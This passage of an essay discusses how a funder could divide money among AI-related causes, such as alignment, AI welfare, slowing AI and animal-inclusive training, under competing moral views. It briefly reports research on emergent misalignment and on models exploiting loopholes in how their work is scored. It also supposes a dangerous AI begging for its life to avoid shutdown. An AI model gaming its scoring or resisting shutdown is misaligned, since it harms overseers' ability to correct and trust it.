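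Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, acknowledges tension between people who want to prevent extinction and those who want to prevent astronomical suffering, but points out that both groups want the long-term future to go well if civilisation survives. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, similarly pursues its main ethical aim of reducing involuntary suffering alongside other values and with a strong focus on cooperation, according to its *About us* page.

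A unanimity screen that takes its scores from a pure moral theory can block work that many of the theory's supporters would allow. A funder who consulted those supporters might give some extinction-prevention projects a small negative score instead of a veto.

Some people argue that even a funder who leans towards a suffering-focused view should make survival a top priority, because our descendants will know more than we do and can decide against space settlement if it looks too dangerous. Gloor thinks this argument is much weaker than it seems, because most of the expected suffering comes from futures where thoughtful and compassionate people have lost control and can't make that decision. Survival still has some option value, because later generations might discover something that changes our understanding of these risks.

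### Research on preventing extreme suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, especially those caused by malicious AI systems or by conflict between powerful ones. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. The centre helped write the original paper on the effect and later found that the same thing can happen when a model learns to exploit loopholes in how people score its work.

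The Center on Long-Term Risk also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn to behave that way unasked. Anthropic found that the technique prevented the wider misalignment that comes from exploiting loopholes. The centre narrowed this research to malevolent personas in 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

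The centre's more theoretical research is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AI systems could agree in advance to treat threats against something trivial as seriously as threats against people. If the talks failed, the side that made the threat would destroy the trivial thing and nobody would suffer. The centre is working on proposals to make AI companies' systems more likely to use such agreements, but says a shortage of staff is holding this work back.

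The example's score of 0 on the present-people view is too low for some of the centre's actual research, because a malicious AI model could hurt people alive today. The score better suits research on conflicts that may happen in the distant future.

A believer in the total view has little reason to call this work harmful, but may give it low priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself says the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which makes preventing them less valuable to people with other priorities. A believer in the total view would object strongly to preventing suffering by making a large and mostly happy future less likely. Gloor therefore recommends targeted measures that remove the cause of the suffering and leave the rest of that future intact. Research on bargaining and malicious AI fits this description.

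The work could also backfire, which is a more serious concern. The centre studies how its own projects could make suffering risks worse, including how promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine those improvements. This possibility is a reason for caution on every view. It also leaves unclear whether the work's score is positive or negative, and a unanimity screen handles that uncertainty badly.

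Money in a suffering-focused bucket would go to this research first, but few funders have such a bucket. In the example, the research got nothing under maximising expected choiceworthiness or under most of the bargains.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, about 0.6% of that round. The centre was seeking $400,000 in donations for 2026 to expand its research and keep a year's reserves. Its *Transparency* page lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving and Community Foundation Ireland among its other institutional donors.

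Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is the closest thing to a large pool of money set aside for these concerns. It funds work on conflict between AI systems, AI welfare, and the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. The forum wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. Macroscopic Ventures now describes its budget as up to $100 million a year for grants and investments, including some for animal welfare. It invested early in Anthropic, so its wealth probably depends partly on the success of a company developing the technology it worries about.

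Funders without a suffering-focused bucket can also pay for some of the research that such a bucket would support. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. People worried about extortion between superintelligent systems and people worried about chaos in financial markets could both support this research.

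### The welfare of AI systems

Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* supports research on AI welfare, along with public education and early policy work. Longview, which advises large donors, wants to fund projects such as testing AI systems for proposed signs of consciousness and studying how the law might represent digital minds.

A suffering-focused funder has reason to care about digital sentience because, if computers can suffer, the victims could vastly outnumber the people who will ever live on Earth. Gloor argues that even a 5% credence in digital sentience makes a large difference to the expected harm. A believer in the total view should also care, because digital minds could experience most of the future's happiness as well as most of its suffering.

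People who count only human beings alive today may consider the research worthless, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for projects, acknowledges two real objections to it. People who wrongly come to believe that AI systems have feelings may suffer psychological or economic harm. Excessive sympathy for AI could also block measures against its risks. For example, the public might oppose shutting down a dangerous system because it had begged for its life.

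These objections apply more strongly to campaigns for AI rights than to research. A good test for sentience could show that a system's pleas don't reflect any feeling, and Longview says it is more interested in rigorous and open-minded work than in advocacy. In the example, AI welfare research scores −1 on the present-people view because the funder expects some of the money to increase unjustified sympathy. A programme limited to measurement might score above zero and pass both screens.

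People who care about the long-term future also disagreed with each other. A commenter on a Longview Philanthropy fundraising post endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but felt only "barely positive" about the Digital Sentience Fund, and stressed that they held this opinion weakly. They feared that building the field would mostly attract people who study whether today's AI systems are conscious. They would rather researchers started by asking which minds will eventually fill the universe, and worked backwards.

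The fund's manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, replied that the fund also aimed to improve the long-term future, and that broader research and field-building were among the best ways to do so. Another commenter argued that society will probably decide through politics which minds to build, so the field should prepare now by building a community with a reputation for good research. The critic disagreed about strategy and never called the work harmful. Neither screen would normally block a project because it would do only a little good, but an evaluator with better options wouldn't fund it.

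The funder's delegates approve AI welfare research by 70 votes to 30 if the alternative is leaving the money unspent, but reject it by 80 to 20 if the alternative is incident reporting. A bargain can overcome the present-people view's objection cheaply, because $2 million of incident reporting offsets that view's loss from $10 million of AI welfare research. The suffering-focused bucket would also fund this work eventually. If returns fall in a straight line, as in the simplest version of SFF's method, AI welfare becomes competitive once suffering research has 40% of the money it can use.

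In practice, funding for work on digital sentience comes from a few donors. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a joint programme with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. After the programme closed, Longview had about $2.5 million of vetted projects it could not yet fund. In its 2026 call, Longview expected most initial grants for applied work to be between $50,000 and $2 million, and also offered research fellowships of $55,000–150,000 a year.

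The Navigation Fund has since passed this work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that Astera also plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on research into how the brain produces experience and intelligence, though this is neuroscience rather than AI welfare work.

Broader AI funds tend to give digital sentience a small share of their grants. EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 and will consider work on digital sentience, but it expects this and other work outside catastrophic risk to make up a small minority of grants. In Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Freitas-Groff argued that people neglect the question of whether an AI system finds its experiences good or bad more than the question of whether it is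 conscious. The distinction matters morally because a system could be conscious without being able to suffer.

### Campaigns to slow or pause AI

Of the five, a campaign to slow AI faces the strongest moral objection. During a delay, people would die whom advanced AI might have saved, and the present-people view counts their interests because they are alive now. But even Bostrom's case for haste allows a delay of a few years, so the view opposes a long or pointless pause more clearly than a short one that researchers use well.

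About 62 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths if it worked and kill everyone if it didn't. If a one-year pause in developing it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, the pause saves more people alive today than die because of the delay. If superintelligence would prevent only half the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.4 points. A funder who expects a year of safety research to cut the risk from 10% to 8% should therefore support the pause even if they give no weight to future generations.

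The total view needs a far smaller improvement, since it also counts the future lives that extinction would prevent. A suffering-focused view will probably support slowing AI as well. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* suggests easing the AI arms race as a way to reduce suffering, so that developers take fewer risks and have more time to work out how to prevent suffering in AI systems. But a pause that binds careful developers and lets reckless ones catch up could be bad on all three views.

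Some proposals avoid much of the objection by asking only for the ability to slow down. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, staff at the leading Western AI companies, including founders and chief scientists at several of them, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published their statement. Building these tools doesn't commit anyone to a pause, so the work might pass a weak screen that would block a campaign for an indefinite ban.

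In the example, the slowing campaign beats leaving the money unspent by 70 votes to 30. It also beats incident reporting by 50 to 30, with the suffering-focused delegates indifferent. The campaign is harder to fund through bargaining. On the present-people view, $12 million of incident reporting would be needed to offset the harm from $10 million of campaigning. That package is worth 118 points on the total view, but spending the same $22 million on alignment research is worth 220 points on that view and 88 on the present-people view. The two sides therefore have little reason to agree on the campaign until the best opportunities in alignment research have been funded.

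An evaluator who holds the total view would fund the campaign sooner. If returns diminish linearly, the campaign becomes competitive once alignment research has 30% of the funding it can use, and this evaluator doesn't have to compensate anyone.

Delegated evaluators have funded organisations that want to slow AI. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Of that, $1.39 million was a pledge that depended on other donors also giving. The grant was for general support, so the institute could spend it on research as well as advocacy. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities, so he is already sympathetic to projects that aim to slow AI.

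### Teaching AI systems to consider animals

Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) tries to make future AI systems care about nonhuman beings. According to CaML's *Compassion in Machine Learning*, the group creates artificial documents for pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Models trained on these documents show much more concern for animals, and the effect lasts after typical further training on unrelated subjects. CaML has also contributed to a benchmark that measures whether AI models consider harm to animals.

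People who think animals don't matter morally will usually see the work as worthless but harmless. On Open Philanthropy's human-centric worldview, for instance, the training does harm only if it makes AI systems less useful to people. A model might refuse to help a farmer design a chicken shed, or lecture someone who wants a recipe for lamb. The harm is small if the model mentions the animals' interests and then helps.

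A more general objection is that a small group should not choose the moral values of systems that billions of people may use. This applies to every attempt to shape an AI system's character, including making it care only about humans. CaML partly answers the objection by also training models in moral humility, so that they stay uncertain about which beings matter and avoid locking in one set of values. This training also fits Gloor's concern that developers might give a powerful AI a definition of suffering that leaves out creatures people would later want to protect.

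CaML argues that the work could benefit humans too. An AI system that learns to disregard animals may also learn to disregard other powerless beings, and people could one day be powerless compared with AI. If that is right, even someone who cares only about people has a reason to support the training, so it could pass the strict screen. But the argument depends on how AI systems generalise, and a model could easily learn to value humans but not chickens.

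Under worldview diversification, the money would most naturally come from an animal-inclusive bucket, but that bucket might instead fund campaigns for farm animals, which have a longer record. In the parliament, 70 delegates favour the training over leaving the money unspent and the other 30 are indifferent. In a bargain, no party needs compensation, though the indifferent party will want something in return if its own money pays for the work.

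Delegated evaluation has worked on a small scale. The Freedom track's $83,000 for CaML in 2025 included a matching pledge of $63,000. CaML's *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models* reports earlier support of $110,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Longview, BlueDot Impact and individual donors. A larger budget for the 2025 round may not have helped CaML much. In SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a simulation of how the evaluators would spend another $15 million, neither CaML nor the Center on Long-Term Risk received enough to appear on the published list. One enthusiastic evaluator can secure a project's first grant without making it a priority for additional funding.

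Another fund, described in *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, offered over $300,000 in 2026, with backing from The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute. It expected to support 5–20 projects, mainly to help animal advocates deal with AI.

### Work that every view accepts but none puts first

Incident reporting has the opposite problem. It passes both screens but ranks first on no view, so each bucket's money goes to other projects first. Diminishing returns only partly solve this. Suppose each project in the enlarged example can use up to $50 million, and the value of another dollar falls linearly to zero on every view. The total view's bucket is then split into about $29 million for alignment and $21 million for the slowing campaign. The present-people bucket is split into $23 million for medical AI and $7 million for incident reporting, and all $20 million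 in the suffering-focused bucket goes to suffering research.

Incident reporting gets about $7 million, all from one bucket. Without the slowing campaign, incident reporting would get about $15 million, because the total view's bucket would run short of better options sooner. Adding a divisive project to the list can therefore take money from one that everybody likes.

The next table compares the result with two alternatives. A funder that maximises expected choiceworthiness spends $35 million on alignment, $29 million on incident reporting, $16 million on suffering research, $13 million on the slowing campaign and $6 million on AI welfare. The deal negotiated between the buckets drops the slowing campaign and medical AI, and allocates $35 million to alignment, $40 million to incident reporting and $25 million to suffering research.

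| Method | Incident reporting | Total view | Present-people view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate buckets | $7M | 275 | 159 | 187 |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | $29M | 417 | 121 | 219 |
| Negotiated deal | $40M | 342 | 211 | 214 |

The deal is better than separate buckets on all three views, mostly because the slowing campaign and the medical AI programme no longer work against each other. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also funds plenty of incident reporting, but on the present-people view the outcome is worse than if that view had its own bucket.

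An evaluator meant to find broad support can also fund this kind of work. In 2025, SFF's averaged recommender, which combines the judgements of all the human recommenders, provided $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and $402,000 of the $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These three contributions made up 42% of the money it directed, and each was larger than the contribution from any of the three tracks. They suggest broad appeal but don't prove it, because a high average can also come from one person's strong enthusiasm.

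OAISIS supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, which is similar to incident reporting. The averaged recommender gave it nothing, but it received $251,000 from the Main and Freedom tracks. Projects like this can get funding without a special mechanism when one evaluator thinks exposing failures is the most urgent task. If no evaluator does, a foundation could ask its programmes to contribute to a common fund and make each programme's payment depend on the others', so that none can leave the others to pay.

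## Where the methods conflict, and rules that combine them

The invented funder's $100 million goes to very different projects depending on the method. The next table lists the main results. The brackets show the funder's credence in each view.

| Method | Allocation | Total view (0.5) | Present-people view (0.3) | Suffering-focused view (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity screen, weak or strict | $100M incident reporting | 400 | 500 | 300 |
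| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | $100M alignment research | 1,000 | 400 | −200 |
| Budget split by credence | $50M alignment, $30M medical AI, $20M suffering research | 370 | 440 | 100 |
| Moral parliament, plurality vote | $100M alignment | 1,000 | 400 | −200 |
| Moral parliament, Borda count | $100M incident reporting | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| Bargaining from the budget split | $21.7M alignment, $78.3M incident reporting | 530 | 478 | 192 |
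| Bargaining from nothing spent | $34.0M alignment, $12.8M suffering research, $53.3M incident reporting | 566 | 402 | 219 |
| One evaluator for each view | Same as the budget split | 370 | 440 | 100 |
| The same, plus an averaged evaluator | $45M alignment, $27M medical AI, $18M suffering research, $10M incident reporting | 373 | 446 | 120 |

No method is best for every view. Someone who holds the total view would choose expected choiceworthiness, while people who hold either of the other views would choose the unanimity screen. Nobody would choose the budget split, although a bargain that starts from the split would leave everyone better off than the split itself.

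### Guaranteed shares and wasted money

A bucket guarantees that some money is spent according to a view, but not that the overall result is good by that view's standards. In the example, the gains from the three buckets partly cancel out, and spending the money on incident reporting instead would be better according to all three views.

Splitting can waste even more when a project needs its whole budget to work. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine two flooding mineshafts, with 10 giraffes in one and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others. Partly blocking both kills all the animals, and leaving both open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The decision-maker gives equal credence to a view that values a canary as much as a giraffe and one that values it a quarter as much.

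Dividing the bricks between the shafts scores zero on both views. Tossing a coin to decide which view to follow is worth 15 points on the first and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9, so supporters of the two views should agree to do that, although it isn't the best option on either view. A foundation faces a similar choice when half a grant would leave each of two research groups too small to do useful work.

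### Evidence of portfolios at cross-purposes

It is hard to tell how often this happens in real portfolios. The essay *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* argues that most organisations in effective altruism don't consider how their projects affect other causes, partly because many work on only one.

The best-known suspected conflict is between economic development and animal welfare. People tend to eat more meat as they get richer, so Rethink Priorities warns that efforts to develop poor countries may conflict with efforts to end factory farming. Coefficient Giving runs programmes on both, so its grants could conflict, but the size of any conflict depends on how much each grant changes what people eat. Many pairs of causes don't conflict, such as malaria prevention and AI safety, since preventing malaria doesn't make AI harder to align.

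There is less evidence that any one funder pays both to speed up AI and to slow it down. Coefficient Giving has one worldview that favours technological progress and another that focuses on global catastrophes, but its statement of the policy doesn't discuss whether they clash. A grant for AI tools in medicine might speed up only that use of AI. Macroscopic Ventures comes closer, because it invested early in Anthropic and funds research on the dangers of advanced AI. The investment undermines the grants if Anthropic's success does more to make AI arrive sooner than to make it safer, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether it does.

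Two projects that would each do harm alone can do good together. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* points out that running both campaigns could reduce consumption of both fish and chicken. A funder that screened the campaigns separately might reject both.

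### Freedom to spend and protection from harm

When the budget is split into buckets, one view's bucket can fund something that is gravely wrong according to other views. In the example, the present-people bucket funds a medical AI programme that reduces the total view's score by 150 points. Giving every view a veto would prevent this, but a view with a credence of 0.001 could then block alignment research.

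One possible middle course is to let views pay one another. In a forum comment on his property-rights model, Lloyd argues that the model already accounts for such harms, because one view can pay another not to fund something harmful, and the second view loses the payment if it goes ahead anyway. Lloyd calls this an instance of the Coase theorem, an economic result about how people deal with the harm they do to one another when they can bargain freely.

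Such a deal would be hard to arrange between only two of the invented funder's views. Each $1 million moved from medical AI to incident reporting gains 9 points on the total view and loses 3 on the present-people view. The total view's best way to make up those 3 points is to move $750,000 of its own money from alignment research to medical AI. That loses 11.25 points on the total view, more than the deal gains, so the suffering-focused view would have to bear part of the loss.

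Under Lloyd's arrangement, the harmed view pays to prevent the harm. A funder could instead make the view that causes the harm pay compensation. That seems fairer to the harmed view, but a view that the funder thinks very unlikely could then be owed a large part of the other views' budgets. Scaling the compensation by the funder's credence in the harmed view would prevent this, but the compensation would no longer cover the harm.

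Another option is to count harm more heavily than benefit. Rethink Priorities describes rules that resemble expected choiceworthiness but give extra weight to the views on which an option scores worst. Suppose the invented funder counts each point of harm as k points. Alignment research then scores

6.2 − 0.4k

per $1 million, compared with 4.1 for incident reporting, and stays ahead until k exceeds 5.25. This gives the suffering-focused view some protection without a veto, but it requires a common scale and a choice of k.

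### What the funder has to assume

Every method needs a list of views, and nearly all need weights for them. Expected choiceworthiness also needs a common scale for comparing them. Its supporters argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may have no shared unit. A strict ethics of duty sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, but some versions of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse, so it is unclear how much better an outcome would have to be to offset one forbidden act. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't consider this objection fatal, since some philosophers think a universal scale is possible.

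Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale but requires a disagreement point. In the example, changing that point moves at most about $18 million into or out of alignment research, whereas tripling one view's scores under expected choiceworthiness moves the whole $100 million.

How reasonable these assumptions are depends on who is deciding. Rethink Priorities finds it odd to picture one person's beliefs as bargainers, because a belief held with little confidence would then control some of that person's actions. It thinks the picture applies more literally to a charity or a community, whose members do control separate resources. A foundation that has already given each programme a budget also has a real disagreement point, because each programme would spend its own money if talks failed, whereas a single donor has to invent one.

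### Steady budgets and urgent needs

If one seat in the invented parliament moves from the total view to the present-people view, a majority vote between alignment research and incident reporting can switch the whole $100 million from one to the other. If the money is instead divided into buckets by credence, the same change moves only $1 million.

Choosing between views at random makes funding even less steady. Sempere discusses a proposal to pick a moral theory at random for each decision, with a probability equal to one's credence in it. If the funder drew one view a year and let it control that year's budget, the suffering-focused view would have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting nothing for ten years. Its expected share would be the same as under a fixed split, but few research groups could survive that long without funding.

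Fixed shares have the opposite fault, since the money may not move when one cause suddenly needs it. Open Philanthropy tried to address this when it set aside about 10% of its capital for straightforward charity. It tied half of that to a fixed 5% of each year's giving. The other half could be spent whenever it would do the most good, and GiveWell could spread it over anywhere from about five years to more than 50. GiveWell chose a pace near the fast end but kept some money for unexpected opportunities. An AI funder could do the same for each worldview, with a yearly minimum and a reserve for emergencies. This would protect grantees from sudden cuts and allow heavy spending on a worldview's priorities in a critical year, but it wouldn't prevent grants made under one worldview from undermining those made under another.

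### Combined rules

Several combinations keep some of the protection of separate budgets while reducing the waste. The next table applies five of them to the example.

| Rule | Alignment research | Medical AI | Suffering research | Incident reporting | Scores on the total, present-people and suffering-focused views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to a common core, half split | $25M | $15M | $10M | $50M | 385, 470, 200 |
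| Split, then trade | $21.7M | $0 | $0 | $78.3M | 530, 478, 192 |
| Split with a cap on harm | $50M | $0 | $20M | $30M | 640, 350, 190 |
| Split with a cap and compensation | $35M | $0 | $5M | $60M | 595, 440, 160 |
| Best portfolio that harms no view | $83.3M | $0 | $16.7M | $0 | 850, 333, 0 |

**A common core** is the set of projects that pass a unanimity screen. The funder pays for these first, then splits the rest of the budget. In the example, putting half the money into incident reporting beats the plain split on every view. But in the other half, medical AI and alignment research still partly cancel each other out. Spending $80 million on incident reporting and $20 million on alignment would score 520, 480 and 200, which is at least as good on every view.

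How large the core should be depends on how good the shared projects are. If incident reporting scored only 3, 4 and 0.5 per $1 million, the half-core rule would give the three views 335, 420 and 75, and all three would prefer the plain split. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has something similar to a small core. Its averaged recommender directed about a tenth of the 2025 money, although this method rewards a high average score and doesn't require everyone to approve.

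Kaczmarek and colleagues propose **splitting the funding between moral views and then allowing trades**. This leaves no view worse off than the split alone, but it rewards threats to fund something harmful by the standards of other views.

Some decisions also can't be split, such as whether a foundation should publicly endorse a law to slow AI. For these, the authors suggest giving each view a chance of deciding equal to its credence, and letting the views make deals before the draw. If no deal settles the matter, the funder could hold the draw or take the option most likely to win. One author finds drawing lots over a serious moral question plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". Taking the most likely option avoids the gamble but gives the minority nothing whenever it has no deal to offer.

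### A cap on harm to other views

A cap allows each bucket to fund any project that doesn't do too much harm by another view's standards. Suppose no bucket may fund a project that scores below −2 per $1 million on another view. Alignment research scores exactly −2 on the suffering-focused view, so it is still allowed. Medical AI scores −5 on the total view, so the present-people bucket has to move its $30 million to incident reporting, its next-best project.

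The total view's score rises from 370 to 640 and the suffering-focused view's from 100 to 190, while the present-people view's falls from 440 to 350. The cap therefore does a lot of good on two views by ruling out the third view's first choice, without compensating the third view.

The other two buckets could make up the present-people view's loss by each moving $15 million from its favourite project to incident reporting. The scores would then be 595, 440 and 160, which leaves the present-people view as well off as under the original split and the other two views better off. A cap with compensation is close to a trade, except that the cap is imposed on the present-people bucket.

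The result depends heavily on where the limit is set. A cap at −5 blocks nothing, while one at −1 also blocks alignment research, so the total view's bucket moves to incident reporting too and the scores become 340, 400 and 440. Someone representing the suffering-focused view could therefore gain 250 points for it by claiming that alignment research scores −3 instead of −2. Mowshowitz worried about the same incentive when he considered letting SFF's recommenders enter negative numbers. A funder using a cap would need someone with no stake in the result to estimate the harm.

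Setting the cap at −2 for every view also assumes that the views' points are comparable. If the funder tripled the suffering-focused scores, alignment research would fall to −6 and the cap would block it. The funder could avoid this with a relative limit, such as forbidding any project whose harm per dollar, on any view, exceeds 30% of the good per dollar that view's favourite project does. Medical AI's harm is 50% of that good on the total view, and alignment research's is 20% on the suffering-focused view, so the limit would block only medical AI, whatever scale each view used.

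But measuring total harm can reverse the result. The $30 million for medical AI cancels 30% of what the total view's bucket achieves, while the $50 million for alignment cancels 50% of what the suffering-focused bucket achieves. A 40% limit on total harm would restrict alignment research but not medical AI. The funder has to decide whether a cap should protect small buckets from large ones or stop the projects that do the most harm per dollar.

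Majority voting could replace the fixed limit. Rethink Priorities mentions mixed procedures in which delegates first vote on which proposals to allow and then bargain over the rest. In the example, delegates would vote 50 to 30 to leave the money unspent rather than fund medical AI, with the suffering-focused delegates indifferent. The other three projects would be allowed. If the buckets then split the budget, no further deal would help all of them, so the result would be the same as under the cap, at 640, 350 and 190. A view with very little credence couldn't block anything by itself, but a majority could repeatedly ban a minority's favourite projects.

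### An agreement to limit harm

The closest real example of such a limit concerned writing about the future. In July 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation*, the funder recommended $1 million over two years for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which particularly emphasises preventing future suffering. Open Philanthropy felt ambivalent about EAF's work and thought it could do harm unless EAF communicated it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on "shared objectives between different value systems".

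Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, asked suffering-focused writers not to lead readers to think about causing extinction. They recommended writing about practical ways to prevent extreme suffering, without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They wanted to prevent what other people would consider harm, and also expected benefits for their own cause, including joint retreats with AI alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

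The other side made commitments too. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who write about extinction to acknowledge that a future in which humanity survives could still contain great suffering and, where appropriate, to discuss ways to prevent that suffering. Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours were among the organisations that endorsed the guidelines.

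Unlike the simple cap, this arrangement offered something in return for limiting harm. But the two sides had unequal power, because Beckstead was also one of the two people who investigated the EAF grant. The suffering-focused side was therefore cooperating with someone who influenced its funding. A commenter on *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* thought the trade looked "a bit asymmetric".

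Knutsson objected more strongly, citing the grant and the two sets of guidelines as a leading example of people censoring research and suppressing debate behind the scenes. Both documents put honesty or truth ahead of cooperation when they conflicted, and EAF's allowed researchers to circulate sensitive work privately. But neither was meant to circulate freely in public, and outsiders can't easily tell what people decided not to write. A funder that limits harm in this way may miss arguments that would have changed its mind about which view is right.

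### Judging the whole portfolio

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* proposes applying the no-harm test to all the grants together. Its example has three kinds of project, each with uncertain effects on humans, farmed animals and wild animals. The funder can't choose a single best estimate for any of these effects, so it uses ranges.

| Spending | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
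|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| 1 unit on farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| 1 unit on wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 unit on health, 4 on farmed animals, 5 on wild animals | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each kind of project might harm someone, but the combination helps all three groups even in the worst case.

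A commenter objected that if the funder can add the three effects, it doesn't need the combination. In the worst case, a unit spent on wild animals does 80 points of good overall, so the funder could spend everything on that. The essay's author accepted this, but replied that the funder may not be able to add the effects when the uncertainty is about moral weights. The author also calls the no-harm rule more of a personal preference than a requirement, because it treats doing nothing as a special benchmark, and someone who judges actions only by their results has little reason to do that.

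The invented funder could use this test as a limit and otherwise maximise expected choiceworthiness. It would then spend $83.3 million on alignment research and $16.7 million on suffering research, just enough to bring the total score on the suffering-focused view back to zero. Compared with spending everything on alignment, this gives up 150 points on the total view, while screening each project separately gives up 600. The split changes smoothly with the scores. If alignment research scored −0.1 on the suffering-focused view, about $1 million of suffering research would offset it, whereas a project-by-project screen would still reject all the alignment work.

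The suffering-focused view gains nothing from this portfolio, however, and would end up at −83 if the suffering research meant as an offset did only half as much good as expected. A funder could leave a margin for error by requiring each view to finish well above zero, though this would leave the total view somewhat worse off.

The result also depends on whose grants the funder counts. If the test covered the whole field, the invented scores would require $200 million of suffering research for every $1 billion of alignment research. Macroscopic Ventures, the largest funder focused on these concerns, made about $30 million of grants in 2025, not all of it for suffering research. By that standard, a suffering-focused donor would have a strong reason to fund more suffering research, unless the donor agreed with Gloor that alignment research probably reduces suffering already.
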